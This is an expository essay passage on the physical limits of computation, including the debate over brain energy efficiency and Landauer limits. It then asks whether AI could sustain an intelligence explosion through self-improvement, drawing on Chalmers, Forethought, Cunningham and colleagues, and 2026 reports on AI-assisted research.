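Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. If so, engineers who match the brain will have little room left to improve the hardware, and machines won't get far ahead of brains soon afterwards.

Cannell begins with the errors that random thermal motion causes in a computer. The chance that it flips a bit held by an energy barrier *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). At the Landauer limit the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. At 0.1 eV it is one or two in a hundred, and at 1 eV it is less than one in 10^16. A reliable bit therefore needs about 1 eV, some 56 times the Landauer limit, and Cannell assumes that the machine loses all of this energy as heat.

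He then treats a wire as a row of computers, each about a nanometre long, that copy the bit from one to the next. If each copy takes 1 eV, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 10^-13 joules, which is close to what real chips use. The brain's nerve fibres have a total length of roughly a million kilometres. Sending 10 bits a second along them would take about 1 watt.

The last part of Cannell's case concerns the work done at synapses. When a spike arrives, a synapse roughly multiplies the signal by its own strength and passes on the result. Brains do this with *analogue* signals, in which the size of a current or the number of molecules represents a number. Random variation in a signal of *N* charged particles is typically about √*N*, or a fraction 1/√*N* of the total. To distinguish 256 levels, which is 8 bits of precision, a synapse therefore needs about 256², or 65,536, particles. At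 0.1 eV each, one multiplication takes more than 6,000 eV. He thinks the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 of these a second, which would take between 0.1 and 1 watt.

Wiring and multiplication together therefore need 1 or 2 watts. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts. Carlsmith uses 20, which would double the gap but leave the conclusion much the same.

Cannell also thinks neurons are slow because an animal can't find enough food, or shed enough heat, to run so many synapses any faster. He calculates that electronic parts running at the brain's very low voltage could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons, but a computer's power use rises in proportion to how often its parts switch. If a brain-like machine uses 10 watts with parts that switch a thousand times a second, it needs 10 kilowatts at a million times a second and 10 megawatts at a billion.

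This explains why an animal's brain would be slow, but it doesn't mean that slow thinking is more efficient. If doubling the speed doubles the power, each thought uses the same energy and finishes sooner. There is therefore no reason to run a data centre with a large electricity supply as slowly as a brain.

### Does physics require wires and analogue signals?

The LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil rejected nearly every step of this argument. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) points out that a computer may need 1 eV to hold a bit securely, but it doesn't have to lose all that energy when it erases the bit. In principle it can recover all but the 0.018 eV, however reliable the bit was.

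A signal does not have to lose energy as it travels. A hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without losing energy. Light in a fibre and current in a superconductor come close to this on Earth, and some superconductors work at temperatures that liquid nitrogen can maintain.

A machine needn't use analogue signals either. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most the 16 bits of the inputs, which DaemonicSigil puts at under 0.32 eV. That is nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. But it assumes that all the steps in between are reversible, and they aren't in any ordinary computer. Carlsmith cites a 2011 estimate that the most efficient of the existing designs erases 512 bits for each such multiplication. The possibilities compare like this:

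| Way of multiplying two 8-bit numbers | Energy in eV |
|---|---|
| Digital, erasing only the inputs | under 0.32 |
| Digital, 512 erasures at the Landauer limit | 9 |
| Digital, 512 erasures at 1 eV each | 512 |
| Analogue, 65,536 particles at 0.1 eV each | about 6,000 |

The third row leaves out the wiring inside the multiplier, which Cannell thinks uses enough energy to make digital and analogue designs about equal at 8 bits. The comparison also depends heavily on the precision he chose, because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles the analogue design needs. At the roughly five bits that Bartol's team measured in rat synapses, the analogue energy falls to about 100 eV. Cannell replies that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

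In the comments under the reply, Cannell said that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, "the kind that humans know how to build now". He accepted that reversible machines could eventually do better, and that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation". This settles much of the dispute, because it makes his claim about a limit of engineering rather than physics, and engineers may find a way around it.

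He still doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), a thread inviting technical criticism of his post, he argued that ordinary computers wipe out small errors each time they erase a bit. A reversible machine can't do that without using energy to erase bits, so noise builds up until something corrects it.

Even the narrower claim has problems. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that ordinary metal wires have no such minimum. Chips send signals at about 500 millivolts because their transistors need that much to switch reliably, but the wires alone could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Since the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, chip wires lose about 500,000 times more energy than they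 have to. Closing the gap would take a new kind of switch, or billions of microscopic devices to raise the voltage at the ends of the wires. Byrnes thinks the idea is sound but doesn't expect anyone to manufacture such a chip soon. He considers it a coincidence that Cannell's formula gives roughly the right answer for today's chips.

Another participant in the prize thread asked how the brain could be near any limit when each signal across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that besides passing on a yes or no, a synapse stores its own strength, multiplies, amplifies the signal and adjusts itself as the brain learns. These functions make the figure look less wasteful, but they don't show that a synapse needs 10,000 molecules to perform them. It may use so many partly because molecules diffusing through warm fluid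 carry signals unreliably, much as stray ion channels make very thin axons unreliable.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith asked how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can. His main estimate starts from the 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in a brain. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second in total. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike, to cover its effect and any learning that follows, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs a second. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

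Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and some thought the true figure could be much higher. The branches of a neuron may do complicated processing themselves, and in one study it took a sizeable artificial network to imitate a single neuron. As a rough check, he took image-recognition programs that do part of the work of the visual cortex and scaled them up to the whole brain. To do this, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex such a program replaces, which he compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The resulting estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

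At 10^15 FLOPs a second, a 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 7 million times the energy needed to erase a bit. Even if each operation required 512 erasures, the brain would be using about 13,000 times the minimum. Measurements of neurons suggest a similar gap. Carlsmith reports that a typical spike in the cortex gives off 10 to 100 billion *kT* of energy. Divided among several thousand synapses, that is still millions of *kT* each.

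The physicist Jared Kaplan thinks brains operate so far from the Landauer limit that it is little help in understanding them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he compares using the limit to estimate the brain's computation with using the world's population to put a ceiling on fraudulent votes in an American election. Cells can get much closer to the limit when they do chemistry. Wolpert helped to show that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about a hundredfold of it, although he expects neurons to do far worse.

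None of this gives a strict ceiling, because the number of bits a computation erases does not determine how many FLOPs it takes. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes a huge amount of arithmetic but in principle requires no erasure, since the factors and the number determine each other. If the brain used reversible steps, a conventional computer might need many FLOPs for every bit the brain erased. Kaplan considers reversible steps very unlikely in warm, noisy tissue, where cells make their signals large enough to stand out from the noise and lose the energy as heat.

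Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule. If 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a brain, the brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 per joule, only five times as many. Across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates, the brain could be anywhere from 20 times less efficient than a chip to 500 times more efficient. So brains may be vastly more efficient than computers in how much they learn from a given amount of energy, as is often claimed, but it is far from certain that they are vastly more efficient at computing.

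The brain has a clearer advantage in memory. It keeps its connection strengths at the synapses that use them, while a conventional chip has to fetch them from elsewhere. Cannell estimates that moving 10^15 bits over three centimetres of wire takes 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the power a brain uses. He also estimates that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do the brain's arithmetic but would have less than a thousandth of the memory. Someone who bought 1,000 chips to get enough memory could run about 1,000 such minds at once.

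A machine can be less efficient than a brain and still be worth running. One participant in the prize thread observed that the electricity for a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour.

### How much room do machines have?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far AI could improve if people put no obstacles in its way. It measures the answer in *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the work as a rough note. Its estimates are:

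| What improves | Orders of magnitude | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | AI learns ten million times more efficiently than a person |
| Chips | about 6 | Chips come close to the Landauer limit |
| Number of chips, with energy on Earth | about 5 | Solar power multiplies today's energy supply by 3,000 |
| Number of chips, with all the sun's energy | about 14 | Collectors in space catch all the sun's output |

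Better software and chips together would give 18 orders of magnitude. Making more chips as well would bring the total to 23 using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all of the sun's energy output.

The software estimate is the least reliable. It assumes that a person uses about 10^24 FLOPs in a lifetime of learning, or roughly 30 years at 10^15 a second. Forethought supposed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOPs to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. But Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs a second, so the gap could be anywhere from three to seven orders of magnitude. The training figure is also a guess, because Forethought assumed that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

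Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying, much of what they study is poor material, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The midpoint of the combined range is 12. Taken literally, this means that better software could make it possible to train a model as good as that hypothetical GPT-6 with 10^17 FLOPs, which a brain performs in under two minutes. Better teaching would surely help, but no evidence so far shows that it could help that much.

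At the Landauer limit, a chip could erase about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule. Forethought assumes 10 erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 that today's chips achieve.

Ten erasures is a very optimistic figure. Forethought presents it as a limit for computers that aren't reversible, but existing multiplier designs need 512, and reaching 10 would require making most of the intermediate steps reversible. With 512 erasures, the room for improvement shrinks to 4.8 orders of magnitude. If each erasure also uses 1 eV for reliability, it shrinks to about 3. That is much closer to the factor of 200 that Epoch AI, cited by Forethought, expects from the current kind of chip. Conventional chips therefore probably have two or three orders of magnitude left, and most of the improvement beyond that depends on reversible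 computing.

Newer chips barely change this estimate. Nvidia says its Rubin chip, announced in January 2026, can do 50 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Press reports put its power at around 2 kilowatts, which gives 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Operations on smaller numbers also need fewer erasures, so by Forethought's method efficiency could still improve by a little over six orders of magnitude.

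Energy use has grown faster. Forethought assumed that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts, nearly 1% of the world's average electricity use, although they don't all run at full power. AI companies have therefore already completed some of that growth, and reaching 10% to 30% would now take a ten- to sixtyfold increase.

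The solar estimate is physically possible, but it is hard to imagine anyone carrying it out. The world uses an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity, and 3,000 times that is 10,500 terawatts. Land and sea together absorb about 89,000 terawatts of sunlight, so panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity would have to cover nearly half the planet, including the oceans. Capturing the sun's whole output would mean surrounding it with collectors. These figures show that energy wouldn't soon become an absolute limit, but it is unclear whether anyone would get near them.

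### Fast minds have to be small

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, or a billionth of a second. At that speed, any two parts of Bostrom's 1,500-kilometre computer can exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. But to a mind that runs a million times faster than a person's, the same delay feels a million times longer. For a round trip to feel like 10 milliseconds, it has to take 10 nanoseconds. Light travels 3 metres in that time, so the two parts can be at most 1.5 metres apart.

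| Speed compared with a person | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| The same | 1,500 km |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 km |
| 1 million times | 1.5 m |
| 1 billion times | 1.5 mm |

Each thousandfold increase in speed cuts the available volume by a factor of a billion. A millionfold speed-up still leaves a sphere 1.5 metres across, with a volume of about 1.8 cubic metres. That is more than a thousand times the volume of a human brain, so there is plenty of space for a mind like ours.

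Heat is more of a problem. A machine as efficient as the brain would need 20 megawatts to run a million times faster. Water pumped through the sphere at about 100 litres a second could carry that heat away, warming by 50 degrees. With chips that do 10^13 operations per joule, the machine would need 100 megawatts and five times as much water. That is around 800 times the power of one of Nvidia's 2025 racks, which holds 72 graphics chips in a slightly smaller space and draws about 120 kilowatts.

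Spreading the machine out makes it easier to cool but slower to coordinate. In a data centre 150 metres across, a signal takes at least a millionth of a second to cross and return, which this mind would experience as a second. It could still work well if its parts did most of their thinking separately, but it would then be more like a team than a single person.

Heat also stops engineers from simply shrinking a brain. Cannell calculates that a brain with a tenth of the width and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. He assumes that a full-size brain has a surface of 0.01 square metres, but even a smooth ball of the same volume has nearly 0.06. With the larger figure, the temperature is about 740 kelvin (470°C), which is still hot enough to melt lead. Real brains rely on blood to carry heat away, and a small machine could use a faster flow of a colder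 liquid.

### Planets and explosions

In 1999 Anders Sandberg applied the same limits to much larger machines in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, including a solid computer the size of a planet and a collection of machines spread around a star. The planet-sized computer could hold an enormous amount of memory, but its size would make it slow to coordinate. If it were as big as Jupiter, a signal would take almost a second to travel from one side to the other and back. A mind running a million times faster than a person would experience that delay as 11 days.

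Size makes cooling harder too. Doubling the width of a solid computer gives it eight times as many parts producing heat but only four times as much surface to release that heat. A designer can run the parts more slowly, leave gaps for coolant, or use reversible computing, which is much more attractive at this scale than in a laptop.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how much computing one kilogram of matter could possibly do. He used the quantum mechanical result that a system with energy *E* can change from one distinct state to another at most 2*E*/πħ times a second, where ħ is about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If all the mass of a one-kilogram laptop became energy, *E* = *mc*² gives 9 × 10^16 joules, and the laptop could do about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 10^31 bits. Carlsmith quotes Lloyd's remark that its memory would look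 like "a thermonuclear explosion".

Lloyd's laptop would be about 35 orders of magnitude faster than Carlsmith's figure for the brain, though its operations are much simpler than FLOPs. Nobody has any idea how to build it, and Carlsmith considers limits this high unhelpful for thinking about brains. But these limits do rule out one argument against the transhumanists, that a 1.5-kilogram human brain already computes as much as the known laws of physics allow.

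### What more computing can't solve

Even Lloyd's laptop couldn't solve some problems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof holds no matter how fast the computer is.

A computer could solve other problems by trying every possibility, except that there are too many. Each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possibilities. Since 10^32 is about 2^106, Forethought's full 32 orders of magnitude would let a machine search through only 106 more such choices than it can today. Modern encryption often uses 256-bit keys. Lloyd's laptop would take about 7 billion billion years to try every possible key, at one operation each.

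Clever methods can often avoid such a search. There are about 2 × 10^170 legal positions in Go, far more than any computer could examine, yet programs have beaten the best human players since 2016 by learning which moves are worth considering. Someone guessing an encryption key can't narrow the search in this way unless somebody finds a flaw in the encryption method. So the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for an intelligent machine, and nobody knows how many valuable problems are more like Go than guessing a key.

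Predictions can fail for lack of measurements rather than computing power, so even a mind that ran on the sun's entire energy output would still need to collect data. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. If the errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the useful forecast by only 20 days.

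## Would a mind free of biological limits keep improving itself?

A machine far below the physical limits has room to improve, but people or machines still have to find the improvements. Step 4 of the transhumanist argument assumes that intelligent machines will keep finding them for a long time. I. J. Good expected very rapid improvement, with each machine designing a better one.

People use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for different outcomes. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out that Good cared mainly about the beginning, when a machine about as able as a person would soon become far more able. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the phrase only for abilities that become infinite in a finite time. They prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps speeding up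 even if nobody adds more people or chips. That is a better question because the answer could be yes in a finite universe.

### What Good's argument assumes

Chalmers breaks the argument into three claims:

1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be an AI more intelligent than anyone alive.
3. That will lead to an AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

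The second claim depends on a method of making minds that engineers can keep improving. Chalmers notes that ordinary reproduction isn't obviously one, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Whole-brain emulation isn't one either, because beyond a certain point, improving it only produces a more accurate copy of the same person. He thinks machine learning is one, because engineers can usually improve a learning program or train it for longer. Enhanced brains might start an intelligence explosion, but he suspects that they would be "at best a first stage", because any part that stayed biological would eventually limit the rest.

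The third claim depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can make a correspondingly more intelligent successor. Suppose instead that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they would take effect soon. He points out that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. But Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer working in Berlin in 1941 without Turing's help. This weakens the example, because the time and the available parts must have mattered as well as individual ability.

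Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers avoids this problem by considering particular abilities. If better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, programming ability could grow rapidly on its own. How much this matters beyond programming depends on whether other abilities, such as doing science, improve with it.

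### Adding up the speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a separate argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a short version in 1996. As Chalmers reports it, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Suppose that machines as good as people take over the design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

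2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The sum stays finite because each doubling uses half of the time that was left. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into that day and a half. In his article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped defending the estimate.

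The argument depends on the assumption that every doubling needs the same two years of design work. If each one needed 50% more work than the last, the doublings would take 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.125 and so on, for a total of eight years. If each needed twice as much work as the last, the designers' extra speed would only just compensate, so every doubling would take two years and there would be no explosion.

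Chip design has become harder, but more slowly than that. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that keeping up the usual pace of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is roughly 15% more work each time, so the series would add up to 4.7 years instead of four. Diminishing returns like those in chip design therefore wouldn't be enough to stop a speed explosion.

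Manufacturing time would keep speed from ever becoming infinite, though. Making an advanced chip takes about three months, no matter how fast its designers think. If each doubling of speed takes at least that long, speed can rise at most sixteenfold a year, which would still be astonishing.

### Faster or more intelligent?

The speed explosion does not make the designers any cleverer. In 2012 Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist whose definition of intelligence appears in the first section, distinguished the two explosions by considering a mind's surroundings. If a simulated society and its simulated world both ran a thousand times faster, nobody inside would notice. They would solve the same problems in the same number of simulated days and be no more intelligent.

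If a mind speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has longer to think before each action and will usually do better, like a chess player who has an hour for a move instead of a minute. Under a definition of intelligence based on success, the faster mind is therefore somewhat more intelligent, though the extra speed wouldn't give Vinge's dog a human insight.

The two explosions could also happen together. Chalmers imagines that each generation is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. After ten generations, in just under four years, the machines would be about 2.6 times as intelligent, by whatever measure he is using, and a thousand times as fast. He adds that even if the gains in intelligence ran out, the extra speed would produce some of the same effects.

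### Do improvements get harder to find?

Recent work concentrates on software, because a company can improve its software without building a factory. Researchers usually measure software by how much computation it takes to train a model of a given ability, so software that needs half as much counts as twice as good. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to match it at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, which means the software became twice as good about every nine months.

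Let *r* be the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent on it so far. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one did, but the research also goes twice as fast, so the time stays the same. In general, each doubling takes

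2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. That is 0.89 at *r* = 1.2, so progress accelerates, and 1.35 at *r* = 0.7, so it slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
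| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4 days | 10 months |

These figures assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In practice many would duplicate each other's work, which would make both the acceleration when *r* is above 1 and the slowdown when *r* is below 1 more gradual.

Even in the row for *r* = 0.7, where progress slows over time, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in less time than a child takes to grow up. The transhumanists' forecast that technology will pull ahead of biology therefore doesn't depend on an explosion, although a thousandfold gain in software efficiency isn't a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

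### What is *r*?

Nobody knows whether *r* is above or below 1. Estimates for image recognition, game-playing and language fall on both sides. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI took over the research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) reply that existing work has relied on flawed data and models.

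If software and research effort have both been growing steadily, *r* is the growth rate of the first divided by that of the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year, since staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They also list five estimates of how fast software improves. Dividing each by the same growth in effort gives very different answers:

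| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row in their own calculation. The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier studies of a software explosion were too conservative. But it also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help mainly in very large models. If so, clever researchers without much computing power would discover less than these growth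 rates suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could learn more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and measuring how much each team achieved. That would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because no software can be infinitely efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what might happen before then. In the simulation, a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a forum post of the same title, Tom Davidson guesses there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.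 Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more computing power, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as it does now to deliver three years of progress in one. The percentages are judgements, and Forethought acknowledges that guesswork influences the results.

### Waiting for results

A researcher who could think a million times faster would still have to wait for experiments. If waiting takes up 10% of a project's time at ordinary thinking speed, the million-fold increase would make the project just under ten times faster, and by Amdahl's law no further increase could make it fully ten times faster.

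Waiting may well take up a larger share than that in AI research. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing on the final training runs of its models, and most of the rest on experiments. Testing a thousand times as many ideas on the same number of chips would take a very long time.

Eth and Davidson give a good reply in a LessWrong post about their paper. They note that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the waits could keep getting shorter. After software efficiency doubled ten times, an experiment of the same size would need about a thousandth of the computation. The limit on the whole project's speedup would rise from tenfold to about ten thousandfold.

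That works only if small experiments remain informative. But some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so a researcher may have to train a large model to discover them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless beyond what the available computing power can exploit. A company with ten units of computing power would gain from making its algorithms up to ten times better, but further improvements would be useless until it bought more chips. Real AI research probably lies somewhere between this case and Eth and Davidson's picture. Cunningham and colleagues describe attempts to measure the tradeoff between researchers and computing power as inconclusive.

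Acceleration can also stop because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would still need half the original amount. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls on the work AI can't yet help with.

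AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result at once, as in making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration might reach mathematics and software well before messier fields. Chalmers' point about which abilities rise together applies here, because an AI that kept getting better at tests of AI research might do little for medicine.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that the supply of new knowledge will limit AI's improvement. A very intelligent person who grew up in a rainforest might become an expert on plants but wouldn't suddenly discover quantum physics. Models have already read much of what people have written, and testing new ideas in the real world is slow. The post concludes that AI will probably level off at about the ability of a brilliant person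 who remembers everything humanity knows.

The argument is convincing for fields like drug development, where a trial must follow patients for years. But it doesn't justify such a low limit. Developers can now create useful training data by having models attempt problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. People also learn from far less text than models do, as one commenter replied, so there must be much better ways to use existing data. And nothing requires knowledge to run out where human ability stops.

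Money can relieve some of these bottlenecks. If better AI earns more revenue, a company can buy more chips and data, train a better model and earn more again. This loop doesn't need AI to do any research, but its speed is limited by construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

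In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later the designer of the first ARC test, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as something inside a brain that engineers could increase indefinitely. In his view, a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week, because it developed to run a human body in a human society. He adds that most people with extremely high IQs don't achieve anything extraordinary, and that most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people.

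Chollet therefore thinks that civilisation, rather than any individual mind, improves itself. No individual could design a mind better than their own, he argues, but billions of people building on one another's work might do it over a long time. He adds that civilisation has been improving itself for centuries without an intelligence explosion. Science has vastly more researchers and better tools than in 1900, yet he thinks it progresses at roughly the same rate.

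*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that discovery also depends on luck. Einstein was born when earlier discoveries had prepared the way for his. Many breakthroughs come from people who were looking for something else, and a superhuman mind couldn't plan to find what it didn't know was there.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in the same year, arguing that brains that evolved for life on the savanna can design moon rockets, so a mind isn't confined to the problems that shaped it. Surroundings don't fully explain intelligence either, because the same culture gives very different results with a different brain. In the late 1940s two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say about four words. Part of the reason was that a chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech. But apes taught to sign haven't come close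 to a child's command of grammar, even with patient teachers.

Nobody invents quantum physics in isolation, but an AI can use the same libraries and laboratories that people do. It could also run as many thousands of copies that divide up the work and criticise one another. Those copies would form a small civilisation, so Chollet's account of where intelligence comes from is compatible with machines that improve themselves as a group.

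His point about science is the most important, and the model with *r* shows how much it proves. Science may have needed ever more effort for each advance, but until now the extra effort came from a growing number of educated people, and better physics didn't directly produce more physicists. If better AI immediately produces more AI researchers, the same diminishing returns could lead to a different result. His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, since thousands of copies would still have to share the same telescopes and chips.

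### How much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research, though most of the evidence comes from companies that sell them. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. In June it had reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. It also said that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

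OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by its own coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the systems useful, or at least expect to, but the share of computing the systems use is weak evidence of how much they contribute to the research.

Claude could lead a large share of research without speeding it up much. If the part Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the rest. It could also be smaller, because some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

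Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary widely. Engineers surveyed by Anthropic put the gain at about 4 times, while technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, put it at 1.4 to 2 times. Such self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR study found a gain of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered an underestimate because the keenest AI users were less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used evidence of this kind to estimate a gain of 2 times for coding.

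Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test whether AI progress was sustaining itself. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
2. They take *r* to be about 1. The extra 4.5 points must then make research about twice as productive, or each doubling will take longer than the last.
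3. That works out at roughly 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.
4. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity.
5. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, that is an average of 9% per point.

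They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger. Two of their other views support this conclusion: that the fourfold figure is too high, and that gains in research as a whole are smaller than gains on the tasks people do, because research also depends on experiments.

The value of *r* makes this conclusion less certain. If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7% per point, so the engineers' 9% would be enough. A twofold gain over the same 16 points, which is closer to the other evidence, would be only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. The 9% is an average, so the latest models may be adding more per point. AI research probably wasn't in a self-sustaining feedback loop in mid-2026, but nobody had measured it well enough to be sure.

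The speed of progress won't quickly show whether AI can keep improving itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and derives a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement for the process to keep growing. An epidemic can pass that point while there are still only a few cases, and AI research could likewise pass it before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying a lot of chips.

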